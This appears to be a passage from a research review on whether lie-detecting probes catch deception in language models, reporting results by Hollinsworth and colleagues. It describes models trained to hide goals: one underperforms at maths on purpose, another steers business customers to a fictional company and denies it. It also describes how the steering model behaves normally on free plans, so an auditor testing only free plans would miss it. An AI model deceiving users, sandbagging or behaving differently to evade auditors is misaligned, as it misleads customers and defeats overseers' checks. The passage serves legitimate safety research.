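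The three detectors largely failed to transfer from lies told on instruction to lies learned in training. A detector that works on models deliberately trained to lie might still fail on a model that learned to lie by accident. To find out, researchers would have to choose the detector and its cut-off in advance, then test both on a model that had developed the flaw without an experimenter training it in. They would need an independent way to know which of the model's answers were lies, so that they could compare those with its truthful answers. A ranking score near 0.5 would show that the detector does not transfer. For anyone planning to rely on the cut-off, missing nearly every lie at that cut-off would show the same.

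Hollinsworth and colleagues have come closest to running this test. They first retested all seven of Cooney and colleagues' types of organism and added an eighth, using a probe that reads many layers and words at once. Its ranking scores were between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with beliefs about gender, and 0.63 on the one that does badly at maths. The earlier failures therefore came at least partly from the detectors. But a far simpler method did about as well, with a median score of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. It measures how much more probability the model gives to admitting the lie than to denying it.

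The researchers then tested their probes on falsehoods that no experimenter had installed. Models developed in China often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, so the researchers asked six models 90 questions about such subjects. A judge model from another developer decided which answers were false. Every type of probe tested scored at least 0.98 on all the models except the smallest. This is good evidence that a detector can transfer to a natural case. But it was an easier case than a hidden goal, because the experimenters knew which subjects to ask about and kept only answers that the judge considered clearly false or fully truthful.

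Hollinsworth and colleagues think the probe may have scored low on the maths organism because the model did not believe it had the hidden goal when they asked, so its denial was not a lie. Results from another interpretability tool give some support to this explanation, as does the rise in the probe's score to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the model doing badly on purpose. But researchers need separate evidence like this each time they explain a failure this way, because otherwise they could excuse any missed lie by saying that the model believed what it said.

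A detector can score well and still be hard to use. On the organism they made themselves, the probe caught 94% of false denials while wrongly flagging 2% of honest ones. If one denial in a thousand were false, the probe would correctly flag 94 out of 100,000 denials and wrongly flag 1,998, so only about one flag in 22 would be correct.

That organism steers business customers toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, when they ask about renting computer chips, and then denies doing so. It behaves normally with users on the free plan. When free users asked about the hidden goal, it gave the same denial, but the probe flagged only 2% of these replies. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its role for free users, "believes" it has no such goal. If so, the probe may be correct about these replies, but an auditor who tested only the free plan would still approve a model that misleads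 its business customers.
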